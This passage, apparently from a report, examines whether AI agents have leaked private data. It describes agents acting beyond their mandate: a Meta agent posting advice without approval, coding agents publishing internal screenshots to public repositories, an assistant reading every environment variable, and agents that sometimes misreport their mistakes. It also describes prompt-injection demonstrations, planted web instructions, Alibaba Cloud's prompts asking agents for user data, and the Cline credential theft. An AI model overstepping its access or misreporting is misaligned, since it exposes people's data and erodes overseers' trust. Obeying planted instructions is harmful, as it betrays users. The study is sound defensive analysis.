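*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Tony Redmond, 2025) explains that, since the August 2025 fix, Copilot's audit records have included details of the files it reviewed in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document storage service, to answer a prompt. If the patient's letter were stored there, the clinic could look up which answers had drawn on it. But these records do not show where a file's contents went afterwards.

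Employers can get activity records and session transcripts for Claude through Anthropic's compliance service. OpenAI introduced a compliance service for ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 that gave employers time-stamped records of conversations and uploaded files.

Such records would be more useful to the clinic if they included the agent's tool requests. A transcript with only the clerk's question and the final answer contains nothing the clerk hasn't already seen. If the log also lists every message the agent sent and every web address it contacted, ordinary software can compare these with the clinic's usual contacts and flag the unfamiliar ones. Staff would then have a few entries to check instead of dozens of actions per task, though an outsider who received the letter through a familiar service could still go unnoticed.

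## Have planted instructions stolen data from real victims?

If an email tricked the clinic's agent into sending out the patient's letter, the clerk would probably notice nothing, and the clinic's log might not show where the letter went. Public reports could therefore miss thefts that happened. They can also seem to describe thefts that never happened, because journalists and security companies use the word "attack" for four different things:

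- a demonstration, in which a researcher makes an agent send out test data
- hostile text, which somebody has planted where agents might read it
- an obedient agent, which has read a real attacker's text and done what it asked
- a named victim, meaning a known person or organisation that lost data this way

Criminals may never use a flaw that a researcher has demonstrated, and planted instructions can stay on a web page for years without any agent following them.

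### Demonstrations that read like thefts

Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from demonstrations. Several in 2026 concerned coding agents, which often have access to passwords and keys. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in June, Tenet Security showed that outsiders could trick such agents into running code they had chosen. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, 2026) describes a test by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a harmless-looking code repository put credentials at risk through Anthropic's Claude Code.

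Headlines often omit that the attacker was a researcher. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* is about a proof of concept by a security researcher, Rehberger. The data security company Cohesity lists EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, among "confirmed production exploits". EchoLeak affected a product in everyday use, but only the researchers who reported it are known to have exploited it.

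### What surveys found on the web

Researchers can search the public web for planted instructions without waiting for a victim to come forward. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions and got 27,860 matches. After they removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that merely discussed the phrases, 12,075 instances remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two services that scan internet-connected computers supplied another 3,312 instances, for a total of 15,387.

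Very few of these sought data.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the agent's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
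| Obtaining data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because one instance can have several purposes. Of the 13 instances aimed at obtaining data, nine targeted the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four targeted other secrets. Website operators planted most of the 15,387 instances on their own sites, often to keep AI programs away from their content, so the total is not a count of criminals' attempts.

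Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the planted instructions. They gave pages containing 100 of them to 13 models in four formats and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received a page as plain text, without the formatting that can show that a passage is hidden. Some of the lower rates make the models look safer than they are, because pages with all their code were often too long for the models to produce a usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

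These tests show that models sometimes follow instructions in real hostile text. But they were only summarising pages for researchers, so no victim could lose data.

Google searched several editions of the same archive, classified the matches with its Gemini model and had people review the results. In April 2026, it reported that malicious planted instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers. Only a small number aimed to steal data. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some told agents to collect credentials and internet addresses and email them to the attacker. Google considered these attempts unsophisticated, and the one it published looked like a website author's experiment. Google also saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published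 in 2025.

Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. A site can show hostile text only to AI agents and serve the archive an ordinary page. The biggest gap for the clinic is email. An outsider who wanted the patient's letter would email the clinic, and a web survey would not find that message.

### Cases from security companies

Security companies have published cases of planted instructions from the web pages they monitor. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. It grades cases by the attacker's apparent intent, because defenders rarely see which attempts succeed. One case graded "critical", the top grade, is a line in the footer of a personal website, written to get a company's contact data out of AI agents. The grade reflects the harm that could follow if an agent obeyed, not actual harm. In another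 case, a scam advertiser planted 24 instructions on one page to make an automatic checker approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a checker in use.

In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live web pages that the security company Forcepoint had found. One contained instructions for AI assistants to send the page's author a secret key and not to reveal "the flag". Security contests use that term for the hidden answer to a puzzle, so the page may have belonged to a contest. Sewani writes that every case ends with an agent taking a real action, but does not identify any agent that did so or anyone who lost data.

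Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the same website, which tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari's team found even more reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of instances. However, the most common template is a request for random numbers and the next is a request for a story, so people may be copying a joke or a trick for annoying bots.

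*Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, May 2026) cited Google and Forcepoint as reporting that attackers were now using planted instructions against production AI systems. Both had found hostile instructions on real websites, but neither had shown that a production system followed them.

### Hostile text in the second half of 2026

Later reports contain clearer signs of criminal interest. In July, Zscaler described websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency rather than leak data, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way, which shows intent but isn't evidence of a theft.

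The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a known hostile group that put a prompt in its malware to interfere with the AI tools that security staff use to analyze malware, rather than to steal data.

The clearest case of someone asking agents for private data came in December, from a large company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider. After about an hour, many ordinary queries began to fail. Some of the error messages contained a long English text addressed to the agent, with a request for the user's login name, email address and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and instructions. None of this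 was needed to answer the queries.

The developer checked that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud's own systems, and the company then confirmed it. Alibaba Cloud said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it would use any details it collected only for security. It promised to stop sending such prompts. Frequent requests do not explain why the developer also got the text in response to a single request.

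The developer sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any, though it is well placed to find out because the prompt told agents where to send their replies. To find out, users would have to search their own agents' logs for a reply, and most have probably never heard of the incident.

### Thefts from users of coding tools

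Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, is the strongest candidate for a named victim. It used another AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly described how instructions in a bug report could mislead that agent and ultimately expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. About a week later, an outsider used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's tool, which installed other software on users' computers. Khan concluded that somebody had found the test version of his attack and used it on Cline. The theft of the credential is not in doubt, but the role of planted instructions depends more on Khan's account, which the timing supports.

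An earlier case had many more victims but fits the definition less well. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. Once installed, the software started any AI coding agents it found on the computer and prompted them to look for files likely to contain secrets. It then posted stolen data in public repositories under the victims' accounts. Some agents followed the instructions, and real people lost credentials. But this was not indirect prompt injection, because the software was already running on the victims' computers and prompted the agents directly.

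In both cases, the thieves did something visible. Cline's customers received a strange update, and Nx users found new repositories in their accounts. Someone could steal and read the patient's letter without doing anything as noticeable.

| Evidence | Kind | Data known to have been taken |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and the tests by 0DIN, Tenet and Rehberger | Demonstration | None from a victim |
| Surveys by Google and Khodayari and colleagues | Hostile text | None |
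| The 5,200 model runs | Demonstration with real hostile text | None |
| Cases from Forcepoint, Unit 42 and Zscaler | Hostile text | None |
| Criminals' tools, August 2026 | Preparation | None |
| UAC-0099's malicious software | Hostile text, to hinder analysis | None |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages | Hostile text, which the company admits sending | Unknown |
| Cline | Named victim, probably through an obedient agent | A publishing credential |
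| Nx | Named victims, but not indirect prompt injection | Credentials |

None of these cases involves a person whose letter or medical record an agent sent to an outsider.

### How an incident database can blur the count

The OECD's public database of AI incidents includes an April 2026 entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, about Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. The database distinguishes incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could. The entry's explanation, written by an AI system, calls the event an incident because the flaws "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and data got out.

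According to the summary at the top of the same entry, however, a security company called Capsule discovered flaws that would let attackers take corporate data through public web forms, and Microsoft and Salesforce fixed them. The summary names no attacker and no customer that lost anything. The data that got out may well have been Capsule's own test data, which would make the event a demonstration.

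The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official views, but a simple count of the database's rows would not reflect that warning. The count would include a theft that may never have happened. Because the entries are based on news articles, it would also omit any theft that no journalist heard about. Nobody knows the size of either error, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

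When a company fixes a flaw, it often says that it has no evidence of exploitation. That can be true whether the company searched complete records and found nothing or never looked. For EchoLeak, Microsoft went further, saying that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. It does not appear to have published how it reached that conclusion.

A theft through EchoLeak could have left traces in several places. The attacker's email would have stayed in the mailbox unless somebody deleted it. The user's chat history might have contained Copilot's answer. Copilot's audit log should have shown which documents Copilot opened, although the log had gaps at the time. A server or network log might have recorded the automatic web request that carried the data out.

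Customers and Microsoft each held some of these records. Microsoft learned what to look for from Aim's report, about five months before its customers did. Its standard audit plan keeps records for 180 days, so when customers heard about the flaw in June 2025, their logs went back only to mid-December 2024. If the flaw was older than that, customers couldn't use the logs to check for earlier thefts.

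A thorough search for emails resembling Aim's would find anyone who had copied Aim's method, but it might miss an attacker who had discovered the flaw independently and worded the email differently.

MiniMax said it had found no evidence of disclosure to third parties. It also deleted the web addresses from its security logs, which protects customers if somebody breaks into the logs later but makes the company's statement harder for an outsider to check.

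A vendor could make its statement much more informative by specifying which records it searched, what period they covered and what it looked for. A customer could then tell whether the search would have found a theft from its own mailbox.

### How much silence proves

Suppose that N thefts have taken place, and that each has a probability d of coming to light. Here, that means somebody discovers the theft, traces it to planted instructions and publishes the finding. If the thefts are independent, the probability that the public hears of none of them is

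(1 − d)ᴺ

To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were 50 thefts and each had a 1% chance of becoming known, the probability that none would become known is about 61%. With 5 thefts and a 50% chance each, it is about 3%. The absence of known cases is therefore good evidence against even a few thefts that are easy to discover, but weak evidence against dozens that are hard to discover.

If someone initially considered 50 thefts and no thefts equally likely, and d is 1%, hearing nothing would lower the probability of 50 thefts only from 50% to 38%. If they were instead comparing about 300 thefts with none, hearing nothing would lower the probability of the thefts from 50% to 5%.

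Real thefts are unlikely to be independent. One attacker might use the same email to steal data from 50 clinics, and an investigator who found the attacker's server could expose all 50 thefts at once. In the extreme case, where all 50 come to light together or not at all, the probability that none comes to light when d is 1% is 99%, compared with 61% if the thefts were independent.

Nobody knows the value of d. It could be low for thefts that neither cost the victim money nor break anything. Few participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues recognised the attack, and the breached providers in the Dragos study learned of the thefts only from the researchers. Even users who recognise an attack may not report it.

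### Why there may have been few thefts

Another explanation for the silence is that attackers have easier ways to steal data than sending instructions to a clinic, for example, and hoping that its agent obeys. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that an inexperienced hacker had broken into 14 companies by giving AI agents orders directly. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to obtain other people's credentials on a large scale. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that an automatic hacking tool sold in criminal forums ran on stolen AI accounts.

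Google similarly explains that attackers weigh effort against benefits, and that planted instructions used to be hard to write and unreliable even when an agent read them. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals automate more of their work. However, the newest models resist planted instructions far better than those of a year ago, which makes the method less attractive.

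Data theft also tends to be discovered, because an extortionist has to tell the victim about it to get paid, and a fraudster who uses stolen card numbers leaves unexplained charges. If criminals had stolen data from hundreds of organisations through the organisations' own AI agents, some of the victims would probably have received demands and hired investigators.

This is a good argument that there have been no large criminal campaigns, but an extortion demand doesn't show how the data got out. A clinic that received a ransom note with a copy of the patient's letter might blame a stolen password, especially if its agent's log was incomplete. The theft would then become public without anyone counting it as a case of planted instructions. And a thief who wanted one person's diagnosis or a competitor's plans would have no reason to contact the victim, so a few thefts of that sort could easily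 have gone unnoticed.

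## Do agents leak data when nobody attacks them?

An agent can leak information from the patient's letter even if no outsider has tried to trick it. Suppose an insurer emails the clinic about an unpaid bill, and a clerk tells the agent to reply. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the letter along with the invoice, and mentions the diagnosis in its answer. The clerk sees that the task is finished and may not notice the leak.

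Accidental disclosures like this one usually happen in two steps. First, the agent reads more than its task needs. People give agents broad access because it is hard to predict which files a task will require and tedious to approve each one. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents running inside customer databases and project trackers often use an employee's own credentials. Such an agent can open whatever the employee can, and it can search all of those files in seconds, whereas the employee may open only a handful in a day.

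Second, the agent puts some of what it has read into something other people can see, such as a message, a log entry, a form on another company's website, or a file in a shared code repository. Everything in the context can influence the model's output, and the model itself has to select which details to include. Employees make a similar mistake when they paste a whole letter into a chatbot to ask about one paragraph.

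### Contextual integrity

The clinic allowed the agent both to read the letter and to send mail, so we can't tell from the access rules whether the agent did something wrong. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more useful test, contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. Applying the test requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

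In a hypothetical case, Maria asks an agent that can read her calendar and mail to postpone Thursday's meeting with her colleague Tom. The agent finds an email from a hospital about chemotherapy on Thursday. It writes to Tom that Maria has chemotherapy that day and suggests Monday instead.

| | Hospital's email | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|
| About | Maria | Maria |
| Sender | The hospital | Maria's assistant |
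| Recipient | Maria | Tom |
| Information | Her treatment and its date | Her treatment and its date |
| Terms | Medical confidentiality | Arranging a meeting |

The information is the same in both messages, but the second breaks office norms because Tom needs only the new date. The reason might belong in the message if Tom were arranging Maria's sick leave, or it might be harmless if he were a friend who drives her to the hospital. A filter that blocks medical terms would therefore stop some appropriate messages and miss a disclosure in vaguer words.

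Tom will probably assume Maria wanted him to know, so he has no reason to report a leak. The message is in Maria's sent mail, but she asked the assistant to handle the matter so she wouldn't have to. She may find out only when Tom says he is sorry to hear about her illness.

### Tests of agents' discretion

*PrivacyLens* (2024) was an early test of whether models follow privacy norms when they act for a user. An agent built on GPT-4 carried out each task up to the last step, and the model under test took only the final action. Neither larger models nor better prompts fully stopped the leaks. The test covered only general US norms. Because the GPT-4 agent had already gathered the information, the test did not measure whether another model would have read less.

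*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks in simulated websites. Its standard was data minimization: an agent may use potentially sensitive information only if the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all tended to use such information unnecessarily. Instructions in the prompt reduced the leakage. This result is more hopeful than that of *PrivacyLens*, though the two tests differed in their tasks and prompts. *AgentDAM* also found that watching agents work gave a more realistic measure than asking models questions about privacy.

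Data minimization is easier to test than contextual integrity, and in Maria's case both lead to the same conclusion. They can differ when a task requires a disclosure that the person would object to. If Maria's assistant can book a cheaper hotel only by telling the hotel about her illness, the detail is necessary for the task, but Maria might prefer to pay more and keep her illness private.

*CI-Work* (2026) applies contextual integrity to office tasks. Each of its roughly 125 scenarios gives the agent four pieces of information it should share and four it should withhold. Violation rates ranged from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3. The paper also reports leakage rates, which reached 26.66%. These may be lower than the violation rates because an agent can reveal one of the four sensitive items and withhold the other three.

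Agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4, so more cautious agents tended to be somewhat less useful. Agents also leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more to people within the company than to outsiders. Maria's message to Tom is internal, so an agent that is careful with outsiders might still have sent it.

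These rates may not describe current agents, since DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 both date from early 2025. In OpenAI's tests on difficult office tasks, GPT-6 Astra leaked data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests progress. *CI-Work* also used one model, GPT-5.2, both to write the scenarios and to grade the answers, so any errors GPT-5.2 makes about office norms would affect both.

Another test, *Capable but Careless* (2026), examines agents that operate a computer through its screen. It uses invented personal data and deliberately difficult scenarios, and it warns against reading its leakage rates as estimates of harm to real users. It also notes that its judgments about proper disclosure may not hold in other cultures or organisations. In some offices, for instance, colleagues talk openly about their health. The scoring covers only the information each scenario specifies, so an agent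 could reveal something else without losing points.

### The missing configuration file

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, which holds a program's settings, so it read all of the computer's environment variables instead. These are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords among them.

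One of the article's headlines describes an assistant that read entire configuration files across ten sessions and exposed passwords for working systems and access tokens for an HR system. This may be the same case or a second one.

The passwords can count as "leaked" even if no stranger saw them. They entered the agent's context and so probably reached the model's provider, which is reason enough to change them.

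The assistant reportedly admitted the leak, saying "I leaked secrets". An admission like this helps only if someone reads it and checks the log, because a model can report a mistake it didn't make or deny a real one, as agents sometimes did in *AgentTell*.

The account appears to depend on NordLayer, a security company that TechRadar lists among the article's subjects. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that NordLayer sells AI Scout, which shows employers which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use. A story about an agent that exposes passwords is good publicity for such a product. The assistant's behavior is plausible, since reading every setting is an easy way to look for a missing one, but no independent account seems to confirm it.

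### Two hours at Meta

There is better evidence for an incident at Meta in March 2026. The Information saw internal messages and an incident report, which it described in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed its advice, and unauthorised employees could access sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

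The agent did not expose the data itself. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that the agent gave inaccurate advice and that Meta's spokesperson said it made no technical changes. The post was labelled as AI-generated, so the second employee could have known to check it. A wrong answer from a human colleague could have had the same result. The agent's particular fault was publishing its answer without the engineer's approval.

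Meta said that "no user data was mishandled" and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Even if nobody opened any records, employees had access they should not have had. Meta noticed within hours, probably because a large company monitors who can reach its internal systems. Users could not monitor this themselves, so they depended on a journalist who had obtained internal documents to learn about it.

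### Screenshots for the reviewers

The best-documented accidental leak by agents involved far more organisations. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, and some showed unreleased features and customers' billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*).

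Developers often ask an agent to change how a program looks and to show reviewers the result. GitHub let people attach images to a proposed change through a web browser, but not from the command line, where the agents worked. Some agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them. Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, which created a new public repository for two screenshots of a test game.

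At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as reusable instructions within a week, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. An agent at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees published a utility company's billing records, so the victim was outside the company using the agent.

The developers saw the screenshots where they expected them and had no reason to ask where the files were stored. Security teams missed them because 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the accounts the companies monitored. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, adds that the usual scanners search text and would not find a password or a customer's name in a picture. Glow began notifying the organisations on 9 September, and the manufacturer's images were still online when Glow got in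 touch.

Glow, which published the original account, *PixelLeak*, sells security for AI tools on employees' computers. *PixelLeak* does not name the affected organisations, so outsiders can't easily check its totals, but the lab test supports its explanation of the cause.

### Secrets in code written with AI

Coding agents can also leak passwords and keys as text. The security company Apiiro traced one such leak to the "Don't ask again" option in Claude Code, which asks for permission before it runs certain commands. When a user chooses this option, the program saves the approval in a settings file, and any secret in the approved command can be saved with it. Some developers then published these files along with their project folders. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such local settings files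 in public repositories and another 1,160 in other places, including older versions of projects and saved conversations with agents.

The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets such as passwords and keys. GitGuardian reports 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Developers can label a commit, a saved set of changes to a repository, as co-written with Claude Code, and GitGuardian used these labels to compare such commits with others.

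| Period in 2025 | Co-written with Claude Code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 3.2% of commits leaked a secret | 1.5% of all public commits |
| August, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 commits | About 13, for commits by humans only |
| December | 13 secrets per 1,000 commits | About the same |

The yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the worst month, so GitGuardian presumably counted the yearly and monthly figures differently. The 1.5% looks like the number of secrets per commit, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits gives almost exactly that. Some commits contain several secrets, so the share of commits with at least one is probably lower.

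Both sets of figures still show a higher rate for Claude Code over much of 2025, but they don't show that the model was more careless than a person. From April, commits co-written with Claude Code were about twice as long as others on average, which made them more likely to contain a secret. Its users may also have differed from other developers in experience. GitGuardian points out that the developer decides what to publish and can ignore a warning.

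The headline that AI-written code leaks twice as often was out of date by December 2025, when the rates had converged. GitGuardian links the improvement to a new Claude model released in September and to possible changes in how developers worked. The total number of leaks can still rise if agents help people publish more code, and labelled commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

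Some of the remaining leaks happen because users copy bad examples. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting tools to models. Of these, 2,117 still worked. Popular setup guides often told users to put keys directly into those files.

### Why scanners find these leaks

Public code is unusually easy to check for leaked keys. Anyone can download it without asking permission, and many keys have a fixed format that software can recognise. A scanner can also test whether some keys still work, which removes many false alarms. Each commit is linked to an author, so the scanning company knows whom to tell. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million alert emails in 2025, and GitHub blocks some common types of key before they become public.

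Thieves can run the same kind of scan, so an alert is useful only if the developer cancels the key quickly, and many don't. Of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Secrets are more common in private code than in public code, but harder for outsiders to find. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that 28% of incidents begin outside code, in places such as workplace chats. An agent that posts a password in a private chat may leave a permanent record that no outside scanner can reach. Statistics on public code therefore count one kind of accidental leak well but don't provide an estimate of the others.

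Personal data is difficult to detect even when it is public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found exposed apps that people had built by describing them to an AI coding tool. One contained conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and another had summaries of doctor-patient conversations at a hospital. Some of the apps went offline after Red Access or Axios contacted the companies involved. If an agent at the clinic copied the patient's letter into a public repository as sample text for a new program, a scanner looking for keys would not flag it. The scanner also could not notify the patient, because the commit would carry only the developer's name.

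## When must a victim be told?

An organisation that finds out it has leaked the patient's letter may have a legal duty to say so. In the European Union, this duty comes from the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The GDPR puts most of the responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here, the controller is the clinic. A company that handles the letter on the clinic's behalf, such as a chatbot provider under a business contract, is a processor.

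### Two thresholds

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" outcomes such as "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The disclosure can be accidental. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2022) add that a breach can result from an organisation's own handling of data, without an outside attacker.

The controller must report a breach to its data protection authority, where feasible "not later than 72 hours after having become aware of it". It can send an incomplete report and add details later. It does not have to report a breach that is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms.

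The threshold for telling the people affected is higher than the threshold for telling the authority. Article 34 of the regulation requires it only if the breach is likely to result in a "high risk" to them, and then without undue delay. If the risk falls between the two thresholds, the authority hears about the breach but the victim may not. The harms that count include identity theft, discrimination, damage to reputation and the loss of professional secrecy, so the leak of a letter about a diagnosis could easily qualify.

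The controller is the first to judge the risk. In an earlier breach unrelated to AI, the city of Eindhoven exposed almost all its residents' data internally but did not tell them, because it rated identity theft as "unlikely". The public found out many months later, according to Bitdefender's *Almost all citizens of city of Eindhoven have their personal data exposed*.

If the authority disagrees with a controller's decision not to tell people, it can order the controller to tell them. The text in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification* requires a public announcement, or something equally effective, if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. The controller must also keep a record of every breach, including those it didn't report, so that the authority can check its decisions.

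### What counts as awareness

The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first hint, the controller may investigate briefly before it counts as aware, but it must start the investigation as soon as possible. If a stranger reports receiving a customer's data and encloses proof, the controller is aware at once.

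A leak that nobody detects therefore never starts the 72 hours. Suppose an intruder copies prompts from a hosting company on 1 March, a researcher warns the company on 1 July, and the company tells the clinic on 3 July. The clinic can report to the authority on 6 July and still be on time, although the intruder has had the letter for four months.

The GDPR limits this problem by requiring security appropriate to the risk. The EDPB takes this to include being able to detect breaches promptly, and suggests software that analyses logs and data flows and raises alerts. If a controller is slow to act on a warning and a breach occurred, the authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify. The fine can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, and inadequate security is a separate offence.

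These rules make it riskier for a company not to look for leaks. But an authority must learn of a leak before it can punish anyone for missing it. The law also requires appropriate measures, not perfect ones. A provider could have excellent systems for detecting intruders that would still miss a patient's letter in a chatbot's answer.

### Applying the rule to the letter

The simplest case is when a clinic's agent emails a letter to the wrong person. *Preventing and reporting a data breach*, from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC), gives a misdirected email as a standard example of a breach. The clinic becomes aware of the breach when the recipient writes back or somebody checks the sent mail.

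When a model reproduces the letter from its training data, the letter has been disclosed twice. The first disclosure, on the clinic's website, is clearly a breach, and the clinic has to deal with it once it discovers the mistake. It is less clear whether the second is a breach by the developer. The model's answer discloses personal data to a stranger, even if courts decide that the model itself doesn't contain such data. But a breach also requires a failure of security, and the developer could argue that nobody broke into anything and that the page was public. The EDPB's guidelines don't settle this, since they lightly revise a 2017 text whose examples involve lost USB keys and hacked networks.

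The argument that this is a breach is stronger if the clinic fine-tuned the model on its own confidential records, because the clinic was responsible for keeping those records from strangers. In both cases, the duty to report would depend on somebody recognising the model's answer as a real letter.

### The Dutch position on chatbots

By August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority had received several breach reports about employees who entered personal data into chatbots. In one, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, an employee of a medical practice entered patients' medical data against the employer's instructions. In another, a telecom employee entered a file that included customers' addresses.

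The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024) warns that a chatbot's provider could gain unauthorised access to personal data entered into the chatbot. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, also reported the warning. On this view, the clerk causes a breach by sending the letter to a chatbot the clinic has not allowed, even if nobody at the provider reads it. If the employer's policy allows the chatbot, the authority does not call it a breach, but warns that such use is still often unlawful.

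The NCSC adds that entering personal data into an AI tool counts as processing whether or not the tool stores the data. The GDPR therefore applies to the clerk's action even with zero data retention, although zero retention may reduce the risk to the patient.

The clinic would have to record the breach and, because the letter is medical, would probably have to report it. Whether it must tell the patient is less certain. If the provider confirms that it has deleted the letter and that nobody opened it, the clinic could reasonably conclude that the risk isn't high. The NCSC's guide goes further than Article 34. With some exceptions, it tells organisations to inform the people affected whenever they must report to the authority.

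Eindhoven also treated its employees' uploads as a breach, although Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describes their scope and impact as unclear.

The Dutch approach depends heavily on whether the employer gave permission. If the clinic had approved the chatbot and signed a proper contract with its provider, the clerk could send the same letter without causing a breach. The patient might then see only a general mention of service providers in the clinic's privacy notice.

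### Stolen prompts and fixed flaws

If an intruder steals prompts from a provider that works for the clinic, the provider must tell the clinic without undue delay and doesn't have to assess the risk first. It must also give details to every affected customer. The EDPB considers the clinic aware of the breach once the provider has informed it.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), the Dutch authority's report on breaches in 2025, describes how such a warning can go wrong. Criminals stole a lot of data from an IT supplier, which had too few logs to establish what they took and relied on what the attackers said they had stolen. Some of its customers then wrongly assumed that the theft involved no personal data about their employees or clients. The authority made the supplier send out new information, and it advises organisations to assume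 the worst when in doubt.

A host that stores no prompts might be unable to tell which letters an intruder copied as they passed through. Under that advice, it would then have to warn every customer who sent requests during the intrusion.

If the clerk used a personal account, the provider would probably warn only the clerk.

A flaw that a vendor fixes before anyone exploits it is not a breach. The EDPB distinguishes personal data breaches from other security incidents, and it considers an organisation aware of a breach only once the organisation is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in a real attack. If that is right, its customers had nothing to report.

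In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller that loses an unencrypted USB key must report it, even though it may never learn whether anyone read the files. It must report because it has certainly lost the key and the data on it. With a software flaw, the data stays where it was, and the only possible breach is an access that nobody has confirmed. A lack of evidence is then usually enough to avoid a notice, even if better logs would have revealed a theft.

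### American rules

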